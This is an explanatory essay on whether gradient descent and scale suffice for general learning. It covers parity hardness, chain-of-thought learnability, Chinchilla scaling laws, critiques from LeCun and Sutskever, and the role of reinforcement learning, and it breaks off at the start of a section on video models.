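The amount of data a learner needs can be small even when the amount of computation is hopeless. Joshi and colleagues use a standard bound, a close relative of the Valiant theorem. If the right rule is one of M candidates, a learner that picks any candidate consistent with all its examples needs at most

(2/ε) × (ln M + ln(1/δ))

examples to keep its error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the rule is some fast program 300 bits long. There are 2^300 such programs, or about 10^90. For an error rate of 1% and a 99% chance of success, about 42,500 examples are enough. A modest dataset would do, but checking 10^90 programs against it is out of the question.

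So besides the "enough data" in premise 2, a learner needs a way to find a good candidate without checking them all. Gradient descent is supposed to provide one.

### Parity, where the data suffice and the gradient doesn't

Parity is the standard example of gradient descent failing at this. In the hidden-subset version, somebody secretly picks some positions in a string of bits. A string's label is 1 if the bits in those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees labeled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones.

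With three bits, three examples can be enough to find the secret subset. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the subset and 0 for the others, and suppose the strings 110 and 011 have label 1 and 111 has label 0. Then s₁ + s₂ is odd, s₂ + s₃ is odd, and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. From the first and last of these, s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the subset is the first and third positions. For 30 bits there are about a billion possible subsets, but a few more than 30 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right one, and a computer can solve the equations in roughly 30³ = 27,000 steps.

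Gradient descent follows slopes rather than solving equations. Each slope is an average over examples that measures how well the labels correlate with some quantity the network computes. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so the rules are uncorrelated. As a result, the squares of a quantity's correlations with all the rules have a fixed maximum total, and a quantity that correlates strongly with one rule can correlate only weakly with the rest. If there are a billion rules, the average squared correlation is at most a billionth of that total.

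*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves this. For strings of d bits, the variance of the gradient across the possible secret subsets is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically about 1/33,000 of G, and with 100 bits it is about 10^(−15) of G. Rounding errors and the random choice of examples would drown out a signal that small. A bigger or better-designed network doesn't help, because the bound holds for any architecture whose G is of reasonable size. The result fits Sutskever's explanation of his failure at 31 bits.

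Small secret subsets are much easier to find, because there are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30, compared with about 155 million ways to choose 15. So gradient descent can learn a rule that combines a few features, but it struggles when the answer depends on many features together and no smaller group of them helps predict it.

### A network built to emulate any learner

The failure on parity depends on how engineers use gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example, can in principle learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn. For any efficient learning algorithm, they construct a network of polynomial size and choose its starting parameters so that the updates carry out the algorithm. The starting parameters don't depend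 on the secret the network must learn. For parity, such a network would in effect solve the equations.

They also proved that this universality disappears when each update contains a little noise and averages over all the examples or a large enough batch. Under those conditions, no network of polynomial size learns parity in a polynomial number of updates, whatever its starting parameters.

The positive result has limited practical use because the network's designer has to supply the learning algorithm. Real networks start with random parameters, and nobody knows which algorithm to build in for learning about the world. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. Their proof does refute the general objection that gradient descent on neural networks must be weaker than other efficient methods. If premise 2 means only that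 some starting point and some training schedule would work, it is true for everything that can be learned efficiently.

Some short programs, though, are probably not efficiently learnable by any method. A pseudorandom function mixes its input with a secret key to produce output that looks random. It is short and runs fast, and a few hundred output bits usually determine the key. But a learner that could predict new outputs in polynomial time could also tell the function from true randomness, which would break the cryptography built on it. So no efficient learner can learn a secure pseudorandom function, including any learner that Abbe and Sandon's network could emulate. This limit is broader than the one for parity, which defeats a particular way of training.

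People would fail here too, as they would with Putnam's sequences, so the result doesn't rule out human-level competence. But it means that no practical learner can be guaranteed to find every short, fast program, even with plenty of examples.

### Showing the steps

Learning becomes far easier when the examples include the intermediate steps. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved this for a linear model, which multiplies the earlier tokens by parameters, adds up the results and outputs the token with the highest score. Without intermediate steps, this model can't tell whether exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. It can if it first writes an extra token m, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 if a + b − 2m is at least 1. Each step is a linear rule, and efficient methods for learning linear rules have existed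 for decades.

Malach showed that chains of such steps can carry out any efficient computation, so a linear model can learn any such computation from a suitable set of worked examples. For parity, the number of extra tokens grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, using examples that wrote out every step of the long multiplication. After 17 hours of training on a single graphics processor, it got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4.

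Malach concludes that if some computer program would amount to AGI, then simple next-token predictors could in theory learn it from the right data. But the worked examples in the proof are records of the target program's own internal computation, so getting them requires the program itself or an existing record of its internal steps. Malach acknowledges that acquiring such data "might be costly, or even impossible".

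In Malach's model, every position in the chain has its own parameters, so the number of examples needed grows with the chain's length. Joshi and colleagues studied models that, like real transformers, use the same parameters at every step. For a general class of rules, learning from answers alone can take a number of examples proportional to the number of steps, while using examples that show the steps reduces this to the logarithm of the number of steps. For a chain of 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000, up to constants. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that later work removed the explicit dependence on length, but with a larger factor for the complexity of the rules.

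The saving in computation matters more. When the learner can see the steps, a chain of 1,000 steps gives it 1,000 examples of what to do next. Joshi and colleagues show that it can then learn any Turing machine in polynomial time. A machine with 20 states and three tape symbols has a table of 60 entries, and each recorded step reveals one entry for the learner to fill in. Joshi and colleagues also prove that when the steps are hidden, even chains of simple threshold rules, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough, are hard for every polynomial-time learner, given an assumption from cryptography.

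### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

That assumption needs checking, because two results from late 2026 overturned or weakened beliefs about which problems are hard. In October, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions, takes exponential time. In November, Anthropic published an attack on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and the basis of some newer cryptography.

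| Hard task | What the proof assumes | After the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Learning parity by noisy gradient descent on large batches (Abbe and Sandon) | Nothing unproved | Unaffected |
| Finding the network of a given size that best fits the data | P ≠ NP, the belief that some problems with easily checked answers take more than polynomial time to solve | Still open |
| Predicting pseudorandom functions | Secure pseudorandom functions exist | Neither result refutes it |
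| Learning chains of threshold rules from answers alone (Joshi and colleagues) | Small threshold circuits are hard to learn | Neither result refutes it |

The assumption in the last row, and therefore the theorem's conclusion, holds if any one of several older assumptions is true. These include the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption, of factoring certain large numbers, of finding an unusually short vector in a lattice, and of proving that random logic formulas have no solution, as well as the Diffie–Hellman assumption behind many key exchanges and the existence of certain very simple pseudorandom generators.

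These assumptions all require less than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They rule out polynomial-time methods, while the new 3-SAT algorithms show only that exponential time isn't necessary. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps falls between the two. With 10,000 variables, it would need 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, which is far fewer than 2^10,000 but still impractical. The assumption about random formulas is the most similar to the refuted hypothesis, so it has probably lost the most credibility, but it hasn't been refuted.

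The lattice attack needs a quantum computer, works on lattices with special structure, and takes somewhat more than polynomial time, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The learning theorem relies on general lattices and concerns ordinary computers, so the barriers still hold for now. The evidence for them is largely that nobody has found a fast method, and that evidence is weaker now that AI systems have begun finding such methods.

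### What text and video leave out

None of these theorems is about video, but they suggest that a learner trained only on video is at a disadvantage. This is an inference that no experiment described here tests directly. Text often records the steps of a person's thinking. A textbook works through a calculation line by line, a judge sets out the reasons for a ruling, and a program's source code is a list of steps. Video mostly records the result of the thinking. It may show a chess player staring at the board for ten minutes and then moving a bishop, but not the moves the player considered and rejected. A learner that must predict the bishop's move from such footage gets the answer without the steps that led to it.

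The contrast is weaker for physical events. A video of a cup sliding off a table shows nearly every stage of the fall, and a video of someone folding a shirt shows most of the intermediate shapes. A model might therefore learn a lot from video about how things move but little about how people decide. Text has gaps too, since authors often publish a polished proof and leave out the failed attempts.

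Recorded speech is a partial exception, because people sometimes explain what they are doing as they do it. A teacher might talk through a sum, or a cook might say why they are lowering the heat. A learner trained on audio as well as video would get some chains of steps this way, though everyday talk presumably contains fewer complete ones than textbooks do. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much a learner can achieve with a few fully worked examples and many answers without the steps, which is roughly what video with occasional explanations would provide.

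### Furman's case for a search through programs

Networks sometimes work out the steps for themselves. Zach Furman's January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that this is why deep learning works. Furman hypothesizes that training amounts to a practical search for simple programs built from reusable parts, and so roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. He says many researchers already hold this view informally.

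His clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113 as hours do on a clock. Its training data contained about 30% of all possible pairs, with answers but no working. The network soon memorised those pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers examined the parameters and found that the network had placed the numbers around circles, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. It scored each possible answer with a cosine that is largest when the angles match. It used several circles, and their scores reinforced each other only at the correct answer.

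Furman finds a similar structure in the image classifier InceptionV1. Units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies feed into a unit that detects cars, and simple edge detectors help detect many kinds of object. His other evidence is less direct. A network that can memorise images with random labels can still generalise well when trained on real labels, which makes sense if training tends to find a simple program whenever one exists. Networks with different designs also tend to learn similar internal representations.

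Furman concedes that such clear findings are very rare in large models. He also names two gaps in the account. Nobody has defined exactly which program a given set of parameters contains, because programs are discrete while parameters vary smoothly. Nor has anyone explained how small downhill steps find good programs when every known method of searching for them directly takes exponential time or worse.

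A reader named Artemy pointed out in the comments that all settings of a given network take up the same number of bits, so it isn't obvious what a "shorter" program would be. Furman replied that many settings leave part of the network idle or redundant, so a network with many parameters can be running a much simpler program. A simple program still works after many changes to the unused parts, so more settings implement it and training is more likely to find it. Artemy also asked why architecture and the use of altered copies of the training images matter so much if the preference for simplicity is universal. He suggested one possible answer, that when data is limited, it matters a great deal which programs are short in the network's own "language".

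The more serious objection is that training may not be able to find the simplest program. Another commenter, Mixa, gave the example of parity and recalled an experiment in which a network had to judge several simple pictures and report whether an odd number of them had a certain property. The network stopped learning at around four pictures when it was trained only on the final answer, but it handled up to 20 when it was also trained on the correct judgement for each picture. Furman agreed that gradient descent falls well short of ideal induction, and added the example of pseudorandom functions, which ideal induction would learn quickly and gradient descent would almost never learn.

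Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry Vaintrob had a similar dispute over an earlier version of the idea in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Dmitry argued that training prefers the simplest change to what the network already does, so it can reach the final program only if workable intermediate stages connect it to the random start. Kaarel compared this with evolution, which struggles to produce wheels even though the idea of a wheel is simple. He said people invent wheels and mathematical concepts by thinking about what to make, not by making small improvements to an earlier concept. Lucius replied that such thinking could itself develop through small improvements, as a learner picks up better rules for deciding what to try next.

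On this evidence, Furman's account describes many of deep learning's successes well, but it doesn't extend Solomonoff's guarantee to real networks. The order and content of the training data also matter more for real networks than for ideal induction. Solomonoff's mixture reaches the same weights by any route, while a network can learn only what is within reach of what it has already learned. In Vaintrob's example, a network that already has some grasp of language and logic could solve parity in polynomial time by reasoning its way to the equations. A network that starts from text can pick up that grasp from what people have written, but one trained on video and sound would first have to acquire it from the recordings.

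## Scaling laws and the case that scale is enough

No theorem guarantees that gradient descent will learn to predict the real world well, so people who accept premise 2 rely mainly on measurements. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record how well each one predicts held-back data, and fit a curve to the results. The formula for that curve is called a scaling law. Researchers can use it to forecast the results of larger training runs, but nothing proves that the trend will continue.

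### What ten times the compute buys

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average log loss per token, computed here with the natural logarithm (ln) instead of log₂. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

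- A/N^α is the error that remains because the network is too small. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the error that remains because data and training are limited. B and β do the same jobs for D.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if N and D grew without limit.

So A/N^α measures how far a network of a given size falls short of premise 1, and B/D^β measures how far a given amount of training falls short of premise 2.

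Training takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and computing the gradients takes about 4 more.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

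L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.4 PF-days. The model's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53.

With ten times the compute, we could enlarge the model, the dataset or both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the slope of the loss to zero at a fixed compute C. The best number of tokens per parameter varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are almost equal, this exponent is only about −0.03, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. So we multiply both the parameter count N and the token count D by √10, or about 3.16. The error from model size falls to 0.239 and the error from data to 0.233, which brings the loss down to 2.29. The model's typical (geometric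 mean) probability for the correct token rises from 8.0% to 10.1%.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 × 10^23 | 32 billion | 632 billion | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.07 |

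Each row costs ten times as much as the one before and removes about a third of the loss above E.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law on a model much larger than those they had used to fit it. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published a quite different scaling law, under which ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. The constants in a scaling law therefore depend on how the models were trained as well as on the data.

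### What the irreducible loss leaves out

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor. For example, a sentence that begins "She ordered a" can continue in many sensible ways, and no amount of learning will reveal which one the writer chose.

Nobody can observe E directly, because no model has unlimited size and data. The estimate was 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected fit, which used largely the same runs. The meaning of E also depends on premise 1. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, point out that E equals the true unpredictability of the data only if the models can approximate any function. If this type of network can never learn something, the fitted E also includes the resulting loss.

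We also can't infer much about ability from E. It isn't the loss of a typical adult, and a model doesn't need to reach it to be useful. The loss is an average over all tokens, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, and a model learns to multiply, so its probability for those answers rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The loss on each such token falls by about 7, but the average loss falls by only 0.000007. Two models with nearly the same distance from E can therefore differ in what they can do.

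Video and sound have their own scaling-law constants, which researchers have to measure separately. Much of a video's irreducible loss might come from details that have little to do with competence, such as fluttering leaves.

### How far the curve can be extended

Li and Maddison tested how well the formula predicts runs it wasn't fitted to. It matched all the 2022 data well, but when they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs with up to 50 times as much compute were noticeably worse. They propose a different formula, based on a simplified model of noisy gradient descent, that made better predictions on their own data at up to 1,000 times the compute.

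Even when the formula is fixed, the same training runs can support very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another. A factor of 14 could easily decide whether an expensive training run is affordable.

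Researchers have established that loss falls as compute grows, across many model designs and kinds of data. They are far less certain how far it will fall in a training run much larger than any before.

### Why better prediction might require general abilities

A lower loss matters for the general learner only if it brings ability with it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the release of GPT-3 in 2020, gives a well-known argument that it does:

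1. What people write and film depends on logic, cause and effect, and the fact that objects persist. A perfect predictor would have to take all of these into account.
2. A model learns the easy regularities first, because they reduce the loss fastest.
3. After that, the remaining errors come from harder regularities.
4. When the data are large and varied enough, memorising examples takes up more of the network than a general method does, so the general method becomes the cheapest way to reduce the loss further.
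5. A large enough model with enough data will therefore acquire general abilities, although nobody designed them.

Gwern illustrates the second and third steps with a model that predicts English one character at a time. Random guessing gives a prediction error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. Near that level, the gains are tiny. Always picking the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive reduces it by even less. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because only understanding can remove the errors that are left.

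His example for the fourth step is arithmetic. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition would take, so memorising works better at first. But the internet contains too many sums to store, and eventually the procedure takes less space. The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 made a similar switch from memorising sums to using a procedure.

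Gwern used to find the argument unconvincing. He thought that learning the hard regularities might take more text than exists, or that models might spend all their capacity on surface facts. He changed his mind after GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but had much the same design. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth assumes that gradient descent can find the general method. Parity is an example of how it can sometimes fail, even when the method is short. The gradient is also very weak for an ability that saves less than a thousandth of a bit per character, so the model may need an enormous amount of data to learn it.

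### The Bitter Lesson

A second argument for scale comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Building in human knowledge helps within a single project, where the amount of compute is fixed, but as compute becomes much cheaper over time, methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

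Sutton also advised researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects and symmetry, and to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover such things (*The bitter lesson of AI research*, a copy of the essay). A learner trained on video would then have to discover for itself that the world contains objects.

This is good evidence for a general learner over a collection of special designs, but much weaker evidence that today's learner needs only more compute. Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, and someone could still invent a better general method. Four examples are also too few to establish a law, and in each of them people had a clear way to tell whether the system was succeeding.

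### Falling loss and new abilities

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as compute grows, and the strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

They consider the weak claim easy to test, since the loss could stop falling, but of little interest unless loss is connected with ability. The strong claim is the interesting one, but they argue that nobody can test it in its present form because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model can't plan a journey, a supporter can answer that a larger one will be able to.

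Some sudden jumps in ability may result from how a test is scored, because a score that gives no partial credit can rise sharply while the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and every digit must be correct. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time passes 11% of the time. At 90% per digit it passes 35% of the time, and at 98% it passes 82% of the time.

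Gwern more or less concedes the point about prediction when he asks what a model with a 30% lower loss than GPT-3 could do and answers that he doesn't know. But the claim that scores on existing tests rise predictably with compute lies between the weak claim and the strong one, and it can be tested. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then be expected to score about 69%. This is a prediction about ability, but only on a test that already exists.

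### The case for research

LeCun set out his objections in May 2022, just after DeepMind released Gato, a single transformer that could write text, play video games and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research head at DeepMind, had declared "The game is over", meaning that only scaling remained. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, LeCun replied that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, because several basic concepts are missing and "we don't know how" to clear the obstacles. Machines would have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and predict the effects of their own actions. They would need to summarize a scene abstractly enough for long-term prediction and handle the parts that can't be predicted. They would also have to plan by dividing a task into smaller ones, and all of this would have to work with gradient descent.

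Other critics give similar lists, and often add that a model stops learning once its training ends, whereas people learn all their lives. They also say reliability may be very hard to achieve, since a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is still unsafe. Video worries them in particular, because a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video model can't do the same for frames when there are too many to list. They think more compute doesn't solve these problems, and that it is a mistake to extrapolate a scaling curve when nobody can explain why it has held so far.

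Even Sutskever, who once described success as guaranteed, has become a critic. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies preferred larger training runs because the returns were predictable. But in pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge dataset, and the supply of data for this is finite. He also didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

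Sutskever's deeper reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He inferred that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too.

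A few days later he clarified that he expected scaling to keep improving models without stalling, but thought that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). This view is hardly easier to test than the strong scaling claim unless he specifies what models will be unable to do without it.

### Progress at an unchanged loss

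Scaling up models worked very well until 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, increased pretraining another tenfold but disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

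In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models. On 4 December, Kaplan, now chief scientist at Anthropic, replied by comparing pretraining losses with capability scores, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
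|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's losses are on a different scale from those in the worked example. Larger pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and a score 10 points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, because o3, like o1, is a reasoning model, which developers train further with reinforcement learning and which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller effect of the same kind, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

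These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time. The philosopher Toby Ord separates the two in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* by plotting a reasoning model's test score against the number of tokens it spends thinking. The score rises by the same amount each time the number of tokens is multiplied by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The original model, which thinks only briefly, lies just below the same line. Ord counts that small vertical gap as the benefit of reinforcement learning, and the climb along the line as the benefit of longer thinking. By this count, longer thinking accounts for most of the gain. However, reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so the split depends on which of the two gets credit for that.

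*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with chess puzzles on what reinforcement learning adds. The experiment used models with 20 million to 680 million parameters and many different divisions of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When a model had one attempt at each puzzle, reinforcement learning consistently helped, and the best share of compute to give it rose with total compute. When a model had 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning helped less, and more pretraining was often better. This suggests that, at least in chess, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

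Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. But the technology writer Ramez Naam finds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases speed much more than it raises the difficulty of the problems they can solve, and that the gain on harder problems soon levels off.

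### The return of pretraining

If OpenAI's figures are right, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 after a pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing little change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a huge improvement by GPT-6.2, and a further gap to an unreleased model. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

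Better data and better designs can also lower the loss, without more compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. Estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* put the improvement in efficiency at roughly 3 to 4 times a year, so the same performance takes a third or a quarter of the compute a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times, and says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year. By these figures, efficiency and compute have contributed similar amounts.

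Mertens and colleagues attribute much more of the progress to scale. In their data, the compute used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5, and scale accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. But they calculate compute as 6ND, which leaves out reinforcement learning and thinking time, and their data end in March 2025. The best model in their data is GPT-4.5, which o1 and o3 both beat in Kaplan's comparison. Their result therefore describes the period of pretraining growth much better than the period after it.

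Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much newer data and newer model designs had each improved training efficiency. They took public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on selected pairings of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through broader collection and more careful filtering, which is not purely a matter of scale but is not a new way of learning. These models were tiny, and Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some statistical assumptions can alter efficiency estimates by almost a factor of ten.

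Small experiments may also miss the value of a new design, because many designs help more at larger scales. In a hypothetical example from Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a network that uses only part of itself for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP, and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites experiments that account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale produced a factor of 2,700, and changes that don't produced a factor of only about 2.6. It makes little sense to credit such gains to either scale or method alone, because the methods would have achieved little at small scale, and the same results would have taken far more compute without them.

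### How both sides have fared

The scaling hypothesis explains the progress from 2023 to 2025 much better in a broad version that includes reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Both are general methods that improve with compute, as one would expect from Sutton's lesson. The narrow version, which covers only enlarging a pretrained predictor, does not explain that progress. In a 2020 essay, Gwern also imagined a giant model pretrained on text and video at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks.

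Recent evidence weakens one of LeCun's objections but not another. He said in 2022 that nobody knew how to make machines plan and carry out sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So models now plan and act over long stretches, at least at a computer, using a recipe that recognisably extends the one he considered insufficient. This evidence doesn't address his other main demand, that machines learn how the world works by watching it, because these agents learned largely from text.

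Sutskever's clarified forecast has held up so far. Scaling has continued to improve models, and people still need far less experience than models do to learn something new. Recent gains also fit his point about generalisation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to run its models.

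The timing of the acceleration also suggests that reinforcement learning caused it. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning, only later, though many people attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help develop AI.

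If so, much of the recent progress depended on having tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a pretrained model that already sometimes succeeds, so that there are successes to reward. A learner trained on video and audio would not automatically have either. A model that has read thousands of worked solutions will sometimes solve a new equation, but a model that has watched thousands of hours of cooking may not learn enough from the video to make an omelette even occasionally.

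## What models learn from video

How much a model learns from video depends on what it has to predict. Predicting every pixel, as the four-pixel network did, works badly for real video, because each frame holds hundreds of thousands of numbers and much of the future is uncertain. Developers mostly use one of two methods instead. Generative models predict a compressed version of the video with enough detail to draw the frames, while latent prediction models predict a learned summary that can leave out that detail.

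### Generating the frames

Most generative models begin with a compressor made of two networks. An encoder turns the video into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into frames. Training penalises differences between the original and the decoded frames. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a compressor that reduces 81 colour frames of 256 by 256 pixels from about 15.9 million numbers to about 344,000.

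A second network then learns to predict the compressed video. If it were trained only to minimise squared error, its predictions of uncertain futures would be blurred. For example, if the dot in the toy video were equally likely to move left or right, the prediction with the smallest squared error would be a half-bright dot in each place, which never happens.

A technique called flow matching avoids this. During training, it blends the compressed video with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the video. If a number in the compressed video is 2 and the noise is −1, an equal blend is 0.5 and the correct direction is 2 − (−1) = 3. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the directions it predicts. Different starting noise leads to different videos, so the dot moves left in some and right in others.

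### Predicting a summary

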